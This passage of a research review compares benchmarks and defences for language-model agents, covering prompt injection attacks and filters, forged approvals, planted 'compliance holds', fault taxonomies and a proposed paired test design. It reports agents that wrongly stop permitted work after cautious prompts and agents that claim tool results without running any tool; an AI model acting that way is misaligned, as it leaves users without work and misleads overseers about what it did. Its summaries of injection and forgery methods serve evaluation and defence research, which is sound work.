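| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Removes results that a classifier flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
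| PIGuard | Same, with another classifier | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Same, with another classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Picks the allowed tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions as it works | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans ahead, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

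Every defence that kept attack success below 5% also lost at least 23 percentage points of ordinary task completion, with DRIFT losing the least. The gains at the top of the table may be chance, since ten points is only six tasks. CaMeL's zeros may partly reflect its setup, because it needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests for that reason.

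Some of these defences look even worse on newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks, and the standard attack succeeded against it only 0.9% of the time. Adding PIGuard cut its completion rate by 58 points, to 13.3%, while guarding against attacks that almost never worked. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

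I doubt Li and colleagues' suggestion that helpful instructions explain all of the filters' losses. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such filters on harmless tool results. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 30.1% of the results in AgentDojo and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change.

If each result independently had a 30.1% chance of a false alarm, a task with seven results would have a 92% chance of at least one. The same ProtectAI classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages, so a filter's false-alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't reliably predict its rate in an agent. Some other classifiers did much better, and one flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo results.

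AgentDyn also prevents agents from sensibly checking an odd notice with the user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. An agent that doubted a notice therefore had to accept it or give up. Most of the helpful instructions are ordinary steps, such as entering a code, so a low score is only indirect evidence that an agent would reject a notice that a tool had changed.

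### Clinging to an outdated manual

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, tested agents with written guides that contradicted the environment. In some tasks they put false details in the guide and left the environment unchanged. In others they changed the environment, so that a correct guide became outdated. Every task remained solvable.

They tested five models on simulated navigation, cooking and a dungeon game, with 100 tasks per condition. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of the five overall, and for people who tried a sample of the tasks.

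| Guide | GPT-4.1 mini, navigation | People, navigation | GPT-4.1 mini, game | People, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 70% | 61% |
| False | 72% | 72% | 12% | 44% |
| Outdated | 65% | 78% | 42% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 44% | 16% | 33% |

In the game, GPT-4.1 mini did no better with a false guide than with no guide. People coped better, though only five took part. The scores don't show whether false guides are generally harder to handle than outdated ones, because the two kinds of edit changed different things.

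Fu and colleagues report how often agents succeeded, but not how often they followed the guide when it contradicted what they saw. Their examples show that this happened. In one cooking task, the guide said to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent found corn in the store and refused to buy it because the guide said it should come from the farm.

Rejecting an outdated guide completely would also be a mistake, because it can still help a great deal if the agent can work out which steps no longer apply. On a copy of a discussion website, GPT-4o completed 86.7% of tasks with a correct guide, 56.2% with the same guide after the interface changed, and 11.4% with no guide.

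### Training and prompting for suspicion

Training a model to resist planted instructions can also make it less likely to follow genuine ones. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested SecAlign++, a training method that teaches a model to follow the user's task over instructions planted in its input. On AgentDyn, the training cut the success rate of attacks against Gemma-4-12B from 53.4% to 1.0%, but task completion without attacks also fell, from 61.7% to 45.6%.

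Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training examples repeatedly teach the model not to follow instructions in tool results, but rarely reward it for following a legitimate one. In one case they describe, an error message named the corrected version of a menu to publish, but a model trained with SecAlign++ published the original. They chose such cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

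The same study shows that training doesn't have to reduce task completion this much. In the study's own method, the model first invents tasks that often require it to act on advice from a tool. It then learns to behave as it did before training, whether or not the tool results contain planted text. This lowered attack success on AgentDyn to 1.6%, while task completion stayed at 60.0%. The attacks did not adapt to the trained model, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

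Warnings in the prompt have mixed effects too. When Fu and colleagues warned agents that a guide might be wrong, success on cooking tasks with missing ingredients rose from 48% to 60%, but success with a correct guide fell from 65% to 58%. If a share q of guides have this fault and the rest are correct, the average gain in percentage points is

12q − 7(1 − q)

The warning therefore helps on balance only if more than 37% of the guides are faulty. In navigation, it didn't help even when the guide was wrong.

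Recent models show a similar pattern with online fraud. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models carry out tasks on rebuilt scam websites and on legitimate ones. The scams deceived the models in 11% to 35% of cases. A one-sentence warning reduced this, but also made the models less likely to complete tasks on the legitimate sites. When asked only whether each site was a scam, the models recognized 88% to 100% of the scams and wrongly accused at most 9% of the legitimate sites. Much of the problem was therefore that the models didn't use this ability while working on something else.

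Suspicion aimed at the wrong thing can even increase false acceptance. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted urgent "compliance holds" in documents and other untrusted text, while the official records still allowed the work. The agent should have carried on, after checking if necessary. The table shows how often, across 51 task pairs, an agent completed the task without the false hold but failed it with the hold.

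| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt made agents less likely to act, but no more likely to question the warning. Gemini completed 96% of tasks without a false hold under either prompt, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. For GPT-5.4, that rate fell from 88% to 71%, so the prompt made it less useful even without an attack.

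### Testing both errors in the same agents

Xiao also tested a prompt that told agents to check a warning against authoritative records before stopping, and labelled how trustworthy each source was. On 15 document tasks with a false hold, Gemini completed 13% with the cautious prompt and 100% with this one, while GPT-5.4 completed 33% and 73%.

In another condition, Xiao also changed the official approval record. Xiao describes this as a stronger attack, but the record really had changed, so the agent was right to stop. With the checking prompt, DeepSeek stopped in all of these cases, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini each stopped in 93%. Checking kept DeepSeek and Gemini from often accepting false holds or continuing after a real change, but GPT-5.4 still accepted 27% of the false holds.

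This is good evidence that agents can use a trustworthy record but weaker evidence of how they would behave in practice. The experimenter supplied correct trust labels, each task ran only once, and checking helped GPT-5.4 much less on a set of publishing tasks, where completion rose from 31% to 38%. Xiao changed the official record only under the checking prompt, so the results don't show how often the ordinary or cautious agents would have ignored a real hold.

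NetInjectBench also tests both sides, using forged approvals and genuinely approved changes with the same three models.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, plausible forgeries | Approved changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 0 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 37.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 30 of 30 |
| Check against the approval record | 0.0% | 0 of 30 |

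The safety instructions reduced false acceptance without causing any false rejections, so added suspicion doesn't always have a visible downside. But this result comes from only thirty cases across ten scenarios. The last row follows almost directly from the design, because the program allowed a change only if it matched the official record, and no attacker in the test could alter that record. Shayoni and colleagues note that the check would fail if someone altered the record.

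Neither study changes how a tool works. AgentDyn and RAISED measure attack success and task completion in the same agents, but they do not match their attacks to genuine notices, and a task can fail for many other reasons. None of these studies shows the same agent the same notice of a changed tool, once when it is true and once when it is forged, and counts how often the agent rejects the true notice and accepts the forged one.

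## What existing robustness benchmarks mix together

Most robustness benchmarks for agents inject many kinds of fault and report a few averages. The groups of faults they average rarely correspond to corrupted perception and changed dynamics, even when the labels sound the same. Zhou and colleagues sort the 22 disturbances in AgentRobustBench by the part of the decision process they are meant to affect. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine tool faults by whether the agent receives an error. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by whether they come from the user or from a tool. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split in a training method called NoisyAgent. Froger and colleagues report a single score for the Noise part of Gaia2.

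| Suite and label | Stored state | Effect of the agent's calls | What the agent reads | Duration | Scores by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRobustBench, "observation" | None, since no tool runs | None | Reworded request or tool description, same meaning | Whole task | Yes |
| AgentRobustBench, "action" | None | None | An extra tool with the same name or a similar purpose | Whole task | Yes |
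| AgentRobustBench, "reward" | None | None | An extra tool, plus advertised costs or speeds | Whole task | Yes |
| AgentRobustBench, "transition" | None | None | An error in place of the first reply | One call | Yes |
| Bench2Robust, explicit | Unchanged by the failed call | No effect | An error | One call, or the whole task if the tool is blocked | Yes, but faults overlap |
| Bench2Robust, silent | Changes as usual | Usual effect | Missing, old or wrong values | One call | Yes, but faults overlap |
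| Gaia2 Noise | Irrelevant events add items such as spam | Some calls fail, some need a new form | Errors, altered signatures, true but irrelevant notices | Mixed | No |
| AgentNoiseBench, tool noise | Unclear when an update fails | Unclear when an update fails | Errors, and missing, false, misleading or surplus text | Mixed | Mainly by source |
| NoisyAgent, tool noise | Changes as usual, going by the formula | Usual effect, going by the formula | The same kinds of text | Random replies | No |

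None of the rows contains an outside event that the agent needs to act on, or a call that succeeds with a new effect.

### What AgentRobustBench's classes contain

Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five older benchmarks and made 3,522 disturbed versions. A program compares the model's tool call with the correct one, so no tool has to run. Across 21 models, observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, action disturbances mostly by 10 to 20, transition disturbances by about 30, and reward disturbances by about 40.

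These figures seem to show that agents cope well with corrupted perception and badly with changed dynamics. The test items don't support that reading.

The observation class consists of typos in the user's request and paraphrases of the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions. No item alters a tool result. Zhou and colleagues also tried to keep the meaning the same. They had a language model grade 196 pairs of original and altered text for equivalence, and the average scores for the four types ranged from 4.72 to 5.00 out of 5. The small loss therefore shows that models can read a request to "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", but not how they would handle a reservation with the wrong return date.

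The perturbations in the reward class are also edits to text. In one item, the user wants to add a lunch to her calendar with a tool called AddAgenda. The altered version adds "Please use a cost-effective option" to her request, introduces a second tool called AddAgenda_1, and lists costs in the tool descriptions. The correct answer is still AddAgenda. In these items, models often picked a tool because its name suggested efficiency, even though its description listed a higher cost.

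In a decision process, the reward is the rule for scoring what happens, and that rule is the same in both versions. Only the text the agent reads and the list of tools it can choose from change. The largest losses in this class came from items that shorten the correct tool's name. In the published example, a tool with the original full name stays in the list as the wrong answer. The agent then faces a hard choice between two tools, which has little to do with rewards.

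The transition items work like this:

1. The model writes its first tool call.
2. The test program intercepts the call and returns one of six fixed error messages.
3. The model gets one more turn.
4. A correct call on that turn earns full credit. A wrong call earns nothing, and neither does giving up.

The list of tools and the correct answer are the same as in the undisturbed task. No tool runs, so there is no state to change. The class measures whether a model makes the correct call after reading an error. Repeating a call is often sensible after a rate limit, but one of the six messages says that the credentials are invalid or expired. In that case the same call would normally fail again, and it would be reasonable to tell the user about the problem, but an agent that tells the user scores zero.

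The failures of one small model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, fit this interpretation. The model failed 808 of the transition items. In 53% of these it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments, and in nearly all the rest it made no call. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model from the same base on disturbed requests and tool lists, with no runtime errors in the training data. This model failed 702 items. Failures without a call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. They attribute the improvement to a more persistent retry habit. Retrying improves the score here because repeating the call is always correct, which it wouldn't be if the tool had changed.

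The class averages also cover different tasks. One of the five sources, ToolEyes, supplies 51 of the 199 undisturbed tasks but no action or reward items. Zhou and colleagues subtract each class's accuracy from the accuracy on all 199, so some of the gap between the reward and transition accuracy losses may come from the difference in tasks.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that the tested models tolerate rewording but often make mistakes when they encounter one error message or a plausible second tool. It also shows that a larger model isn't always better. In one family, the transition loss was 29.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39.6 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

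### Schema drift without a changed schema

Several suites use "schema drift" as the name of an error message. The term should mean a change in a tool's schema, which is the formal description of what the tool accepts or returns.

AgentRobustBench's list of disturbances describes this error as a notice that a parameter is no longer valid, but the test program actually sends a message that the tool's *response* did not match its declared output. The first message would be a reason to change the arguments, and the second would be a reason to retry or use another tool. The tool itself is unchanged in both cases, and the original call earns full marks.

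Zhou and colleagues based this item on a real bug report from LangChain, a software framework for agents, about a crash after an update to a tool's definition. That update was a change of rules, but the test item leaves it out and keeps only the error.

Bench2Robust returns a similar message about an unknown or missing field for 3% of calls. It draws at random for each call, so the same call can succeed on the next attempt. Kraishan's renamed parameter also caused a single error, after which the old name worked again. An agent can do well on all three tests by ignoring the schema information in the message and repeating its call. If a parameter had really been renamed, as in the interface drift described earlier, that agent would fail every time.

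The label matters because readers may wrongly take a good score on schema drift as evidence that an agent can handle updated tools. The tests never check whether the agent reads the new description, finds the new parameter name or stops using a saved procedure.

### One score for Gaia2's Noise part

Froger and colleagues built the Noise part from a 160-scenario subset of Gaia2. Tools fail at random, the signatures of some tools (the form a call must take) change, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrive while the agent works. By default, tools fail with probability 0.1 and ten irrelevant events arrive per minute.

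Each disturbance calls for a different response. After a failure, the agent may need to check the outcome and retry. When a signature changes, the agent has to use the new one, and it should ignore the spam. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best Noise score, 35.4%, and most models scored below 20%. These scores don't show which of the three responses the models got wrong.

A second experiment varied the amount of noise. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of scenarios with no noise, 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the high level. Froger and colleagues raised the tool-error probability and the event frequency together, so failed tool calls could account for the whole decline. The small rise at the low level is probably due to chance. In the main results, the same model scored 27.7% at the default level, about four points higher.

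Gaia2 combines these disturbances for a practical reason. Its checking program compares the changes the agent makes with a list of expected changes, so the researchers can reuse the list if a disturbance leaves the correct actions the same.

This also restricts which outside events they can add. A friend's request for a different meeting time would change the correct actions, so they add only events the agent should ignore. Some scenarios in the Noise part still contain such a request because they come from the Adaptability part. If the agent fails one of these, it may have missed the friend's message among the spam, or it may have mishandled a broken tool before the message arrived.

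### Grouping by source, defect or intent

AgentNoiseBench distinguishes user noise, such as ambiguous or contradictory requests, from tool noise. Wang and colleagues added both kinds to customer-service and delivery tasks, but only tool noise to search questions, and tested 24 models. On the τ²-bench tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate was 81% without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Overall, they report losses of 20% to 30% from tool noise and around 10% from user noise.

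They explain the gap by saying that a model can often repair an unclear request from its knowledge of language, but can't work out the state of the environment when its tools return misleading results. This is plausible, but each group contains both kinds of disturbance. Tool noise includes false values, where only the report is wrong, and execution failures, where the action may not have happened. User noise includes surplus information, which only clutters the request, and shifts in what the user wants, which can be real. If the airline customer now prefers 23 May, the agent should follow her new preference and not treat it as noise.

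Wang and colleagues also break the results down by type, averaged across all scenarios. Execution failures were the most damaging tool fault, with an average score of 0.31, while incomplete and redundant results did less harm. This breakdown is more informative than the split by source, but it doesn't separate failed lookups from failed updates.

NoisyAgent applies the same two sources to training. Its tool noise has the formula

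õ = π_noise(o)

where o is the tool's original reply and õ is the altered reply that the agent receives. The formula covers false values and outright failures alike. Taken literally, it means that the tool has already run. A booking that returns an error would then have gone through, which makes the error a lost acknowledgement, and a retry could create a second booking. Bench2Robust makes the opposite assumption about its errors. If the code follows the formula, an agent could therefore learn a retry habit in one suite that does damage in the other, from faults with the same name.

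Training with noise helped the small model Qwen3-8B. Under noise, it completed 24.1% of retail tasks before training, 31.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36.4% after training with noise. On undisturbed tasks, it completed 46.5% after ordinary training and 47.6% after training with noise, so the added noise helped mostly on noisy tasks. Under noise, the model also made 11.4 tool calls per task after training with noise, compared with 13.9 before any training. Chen and Cai's team see this as a sign that it avoids redundant calls. It could also mean that the model checks suspicious results less often. There is only one score under noise for each kind of task, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

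AgentCheck sorts faults by defect, separating tool-execution faults from data-quality faults. These categories describe what is wrong with a tool's reply but not what caused it. An unexpected return date is bad data only if the stored reservation still has the old date, so the tester has to check the reservation.

Security tests usually group disturbances by intent because they measure what an attacker can achieve. *TrustShiftProbe*, for example, counts changed requests and rewritten answers as one attack, although only a changed request can alter the wrong record. Grouping by intent also puts identical messages in different groups. A poisoned cache and a stale one can return the same old date, and the agent needs the same independent evidence to detect either.

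### Bench2Robust's two equations

Bench2Robust comes closest to separating the disturbances, because its designers wrote out what each fault does to T and to Z. Let ν be the fault that the program draws for a call, and let o be the reply that a working tool would give. In the notation used here, the next state follows

T_inj(s′ | s, a, ν) = T(s′ | s, a) if there is no fault or a silent one

T_inj(s′ | s, a, ν) = 1 if s′ = s, and 0 otherwise, for an explicit fault or a blocked tool

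and the agent reads

C_ν(o) if there is no fault or a silent one

the error message for ν, for an explicit fault or a blocked tool

The function C_ν returns o unchanged when there is no fault. For the three silent faults, it empties important fields, reverts a status to an earlier one (such as from "delivered" to "pending") or changes a number by 10% to 25%. The six explicit faults are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authorization errors, malformed responses and schema drift.

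The silent faults corrupt perception alone, because the call runs normally and only the report is wrong. The explicit faults also change the dynamics when the call is an update. For example, if the agent asks to move a flight and gets an explicit fault, the flight stays where it is, so both the effect and the reply differ from normal. A lookup never changes the record, so T_inj and T are the same and only the reply differs. Bench2Robust's scores for explicit faults combine lookups and updates.

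The equations also make it easy to see what is missing:

- No call takes effect and then returns an error. UndoBench tests such lost acknowledgements.
- No call fails and then returns a success message, as in one of SSCBench's faults.
- No call succeeds with a new effect, as it would after a changed default.
- Nobody other than the agent changes the record during the task because of an injected fault.

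Chen and Nguyen's team acknowledges that real requests can fail after partly taking effect, and describes its rule as a simplifying assumption. Under this rule, an agent in the benchmark can always retry after an error without risking a duplicate.

### Bench2Robust's results

Bench2Robust also controls whether recovery is possible. In the first scenario, retrying the original tool can work. In the second, one tool is blocked for the whole task and the agent must use another. In the third, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the task over. Without this control, a blind retry may succeed only because the random fault disappeared. The third scenario appears only in training, because the existing scoring programs give no credit for stopping when a task is impossible.

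Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten groups of tasks. With faults, success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. In the other combination, Qwen3-8B gained 6 points on 50 airline tasks, but that gain and several of the smallest losses could be due to chance. Models that had high success rates without faults also did worse with them. For example, GLM-4.7's success rate on phone-support tasks fell from 89.5% to 68.4%.

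Each call in these tests has a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per task. Chen and colleagues call this a severe stress test and say it doesn't estimate the failure rates of real services. Their main small model, Qwen3-4B, passed about 64% of 402 retail tasks without faults, 53.2% when 5% of calls were faulty, 49.0% at 10% and 21.6% at 40%.

The next table gives that model's pass rates by type of fault. The second column of figures is for the model with recovery notes in its prompt. These notes list alternative tools, give estimates of how often tasks recover from each error, and include advice to retry once before trying something else. In the last column, the model has also been trained with reinforcement learning on faulty tasks.

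| Fault | Base model | With recovery notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Authorization error | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Schema drift | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Missing values | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Old values | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
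| Wrong values | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The base model passed more often on tasks with silent faults than on tasks with explicit ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that it handles corrupted perception better, because the program draws a fault for every call and one task can therefore appear in several rows. If a task has a timeout and seven other calls, the chance that at least one of those calls is also faulty is

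1 − 0.6⁷ ≈ 97%

ignoring the limits on repeated faults. Even a completely harmless fault would appear in this table with a pass rate far below 64%, because the other faults in the same tasks would pull it down. Longer tasks also collect more faults and may be harder to begin with.

The scoring may also penalise silent faults less. A failed update leaves the task unfinished until the agent repeats it, but a wrong value may never reach the final record, as in Kraishan's test.

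The effect of the recovery notes is more suggestive. They raised the pass rate by 12 to 25 points for explicit faults but by only 2.7 points for old values, and lowered it by 4.6 points for wrong values. This fits the idea that advice to retry helps mainly when the agent knows something has failed. However, the overlap between faults affects this comparison too, and the figures have no error ranges. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as descriptive and don't claim that the faults work through different mechanisms.

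AgentNoiseBench also found explicit failures especially harmful, but ToolMaze and AgentCheck found false data worse than errors. As with ToolMaze and Kraishan's test, differences in fault placement and scoring probably explain much of this disagreement, so none of these results is a general ranking of how difficult the faults are for agents.

### Reasons for mixing disturbances

Benchmarks usually mix different kinds of disturbance for the sake of realism. Zhou and colleagues point out that production systems face typos, confusing tool names and unreliable services, while older benchmarks assumed none of these occurred. They linked every disturbance to a bug report or a published study. Wang and colleagues built their categories from records of real interactions, looking for problems that were both common and damaging.

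A mixed score is the right measure of how well an agent will do in a particular service, but only if the benchmark's mixture resembles that service. None of these suites establishes that it does. A bug report shows that a fault has happened, but not how often. AgentRobustBench gives its types roughly equal numbers of items, and Bench2Robust uses deliberately high rates. A company whose tools rarely time out but change every month would learn little from either benchmark's average score.

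Another reason is that Wang and colleagues require every disturbed task to stay solvable, so that they can blame a failure on the agent. This makes the tests fairer, but the tasks also keep their original objectives, so the disturbance is always an obstacle to reaching them. An agent that always tries to restore the situation it expected would rarely lose points for doing so, even though it would also undo the husband's edit.

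Training provides another reason. Zhou and colleagues borrow from robotics the idea of varying many conditions at once, so that agents are less likely to meet something new in the real world. This variety may well produce better agents, but it also makes it hard to tell what they have learned, as the NoisyAgent results illustrate.

### Visibility, persistence, timing and intent

Even a benchmark that labelled every fault by its effect on T and Z would need to keep several other differences under control.

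Visibility is the most serious confound. In Bench2Robust, every fault that stops a call returns an error, and every fault that only falsifies the reply is silent, so a difference between the two groups could be due to whether the call was stopped or whether the fault was visible. Visibility alone has a large effect, since Kraishan's agents noticed explicit failures far more often than silent corruption. Examples of the two missing combinations are a changed default, which silently changes the dynamics, and a lost acknowledgement, which is a perception fault with an error message.

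How long a fault lasts also varies between suites. An AgentRobustBench error replaces a single reply, while a real change to a tool's parameters lasts until someone changes them again. In Bench2Robust, a tool that isn't blocked can return at most two faulty replies in a row, so the third call always works. An agent could get past every explicit fault on such a tool by sending the same call three times, without understanding the errors. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from brief explicit errors about twice as often as from permanent ones.

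Benchmarks also differ in when faults occur. Zhou and colleagues always put the error at the first call so that all models face it at the same point. Wang and colleagues compared early, middle and late noise in four model families, and noise in the middle of the task did the most damage in all four. Lookups tend to come before updates, so if a test corrupts lookups and blocks updates, the blocked updates might appear to do more harm only because they happen later.

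Intent changes how damaging a fault is, because an attacker can choose it. The noise in AgentNoiseBench lies somewhere between accident and attack. A language model writes the disturbances, following a prompt θ that the researchers chose to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent:

θ* = arg max over θ of the reference agent's loss, provided the task remains solvable

The researchers then test every model with the same prompt. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but comparisons between types of noise depend partly on how well the search found harmful examples of each type. The choice of example can matter as much as the type, since the agents that Yang and colleagues tested passed on believable false answers far more often than unrelated ones.

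## A test design that separates the two

A test that separates corrupted perception from changed dynamics has to vary each one while holding the other fixed. Robotics software already allows this, and two benchmarks for language models come close to doing it.

### Benchmarks that vary one disturbance at a time

Robust Gymnasium has separate modules for disturbing a robot's sensors and its environment. The code on its documentation page *Observation Disruptor* simulates the robot's movement before adding noise to the sensor reading, so the noise does not alter the robot's true position. A third module alters the robot's command before the simulator carries it out. This also counts as changed dynamics here, because the same command then leads to a different next state.

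Users can combine these modules, but Gu and colleagues didn't cross them in their main experiments. They tested sensor noise on a simulated running robot with two standard learning algorithms, and changes to gravity, wind and body shape on other robots with a different algorithm. Performance fell in both cases, but the results can't show which disturbance did more harm.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested language models on a grid game in which they had to collect three keys and leave through a door. A model saw only the 5×5 squares around it. The game showed up to 20% of squares incorrectly and made up to 10% of moves fail. It also changed the "weather", which affects how reliably moves work, every 25 steps and teleported the player every 50 steps. With all these disturbances on, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of 50 games on the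 smallest grid and 38% on the largest, while GPT-5.2 fell from 48% to 26%.

They then switched off every disturbance except one. This is the right kind of comparison, but each data point covers only five games, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the player teleported every 10 steps, and moderate misreading seemed to help two models, but both results could easily be due to chance.

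The categories also overlap. "Noisy signals" includes misread squares, which are corrupted perception, and failed moves, which are changed dynamics. The model can see in the game's log when a move has slipped or the environment has shifted, so it often doesn't have to work out what went wrong.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested normal and disturbed versions of the same tasks. In one disturbed version, a robot arm always landed a fixed distance from the commanded position. Their method, InfoSeeker, prompts a model to run small experiments before planning. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of the disturbed arm tasks, while no other method exceeded 6%. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 22%, while no other method exceeded 12%, so the benefit of experimenting depended heavily on the model.

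The paint-mixing task comes closest to separating the two disturbances. The container may already hold unknown paint, which is a difference in the state, or the tubes may be mislabeled, which is a false report. LLM3 in the table is an earlier planning method that learns from its failed attempts.

| Method and model | Normal | Contaminated container | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 64% | 60% | 6% |
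| InfoSeeker, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 76% | 80% | 14% |
| LLM3, GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 10% |
| InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 36% |

Wrong labels did far more damage than the contamination, but they may have been the larger disturbance, because a wrong label can spoil every mix that uses the tube, while the contamination affects only the container. Fang and Ke report no condition that combined the two.

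Fang and Piray's bird experiment includes the missing condition. Each participant played four rounds, one for each combination of a steady or restless bird and weak or strong wind. The effect of each factor on people's learning did not depend significantly on the other. A test of language agents can use the same design.

### One task in four conditions

Suppose the airline agent looks up a reservation with a return flight on 20 May and then adds a bag. The reply to the second call includes a fresh copy of the reservation, so every agent sees the date twice. The customer then asks for a hotel for the night before she flies home.

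Between the two readings, the tester can run either or both of two programs. One makes the reservation tool show the return date two days early, which alters Z. The other plays the husband and moves the flight to 18 May, which alters the state. The airline's passenger lists come from a separate system and stay accurate throughout.

| Condition | Stored return date | Second reading | Passenger list with her name | Correct hotel night |
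|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 May | 20 May | 20 May | 19 May |
| False report | 20 May | 18 May | 20 May | 19 May |
| Real change | 18 May | 18 May | 18 May | 17 May |
| Both | 18 May | 16 May | 18 May | 17 May |

The correct answer depends on the stored date, so the scoring program has to read the database in each condition. To test a change of rules, the tester would edit the tool's code instead of the reservation.

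Let C, P, D and B be the success rates in the clean, false-report, real-change and combined conditions. Then

effect of corrupted perception = [(P − C) + (B − D)] ÷ 2

effect of changed dynamics = [(D − C) + (B − P)] ÷ 2

interaction = B − P − D + C

The main effect of each disturbance is the average of the loss it causes when the other is absent and the loss it causes when the other is present. The interaction shows whether the two disturbances together cause more or less loss than the sum of their separate losses.

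These invented results show why the average score isn't enough.

| Agent | Clean | False report | Real change | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 35% | 62.5% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 40% | 35% | 62.5% |

Corrupted perception lowers Agent A's score by 50 points, and changed dynamics lower it by 5. Agent B loses 5 points from corrupted perception and 50 from changed dynamics. The interaction between the two conditions is zero for both agents. A benchmark that reported only the average would rank the agents equally, although A needs to check reports more carefully and B needs to adapt to changes in how its environment works.

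An interaction between the two disturbances can appear even when the agent handles each exactly as it would without the other, because a run that either one would ruin still counts as only one failure. Suppose each disturbance alone cuts success from 80% to 40%. Adding the losses gives a predicted success rate of 0% with both. If each disturbance independently ruins half of the runs that would have succeeded, the rate will be 20%, which is an interaction of 20 points. A more interesting interaction would occur if an agent that had caught one false report then dismissed a real change.

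### Making the runs comparable

The tester can keep the four runs alike by splitting them from a common beginning:

1. Run the agent until just before the second reading, then save the conversation and the database.
2. Make four copies and set up one condition in each.
3. Let the agent continue separately in every copy.
4. Log the stored records after each step, every call and its effects, and each reply before and after the injector alters it.
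5. Repeat the continuation several times in every condition, including the clean one.

The two disturbances also need to match in visibility, timing, persistence and intent, because these are confounds in current suites. Here both produce a normal reply with no error and begin at the second reading. The false date has to persist through later lookups, as the husband's edit does, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by looking again. Neither program adapts to the agent the way an attacker might.

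Next, the tester should confirm that each disturbance happened. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, compared each of 250 faulty runs with a clean run on the same input. Ordinary variation sometimes hid the fault. A delay of about 15 seconds in messages between agents changed the measured time by −3 to +26 seconds. They also gave language models the log of one run and asked which of ten fault types had occurred. The best model was right 24.8% of the time, so the tester should record the cause when injecting the fault rather than infer it later.

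Mismatched starting states can also produce a false result. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) illustrates this with invented data on 40 pairs of robot runs. When the runs in each pair start from the same state, the difference between two systems isn't significant (p = 0.109), but pairing the runs by episode number gives p = 0.00003. Fingerprinting the saved database guards against such mismatches.

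The log has to include the tool calls themselves because agents sometimes describe checks they never made. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model.

Repeated clean runs show how much an agent's results vary when nothing is wrong. If an agent solves a task half the time, a quarter of run pairs will show a success in the clean run and a failure in the disturbed run, even if the disturbance is harmless. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.

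### Matched pairs

The false-report and real-change conditions are a matched pair in which the agent receives the same message, "18 May", but the cause differs. The agent can tell the two conditions apart by checking the passenger lists, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

An agent that always trusts the latest reading will book 17 May in both cases, and one that always distrusts a surprising reading will book 19 May in both. Each agent gets half of the individual cases right but never both cases in a pair.

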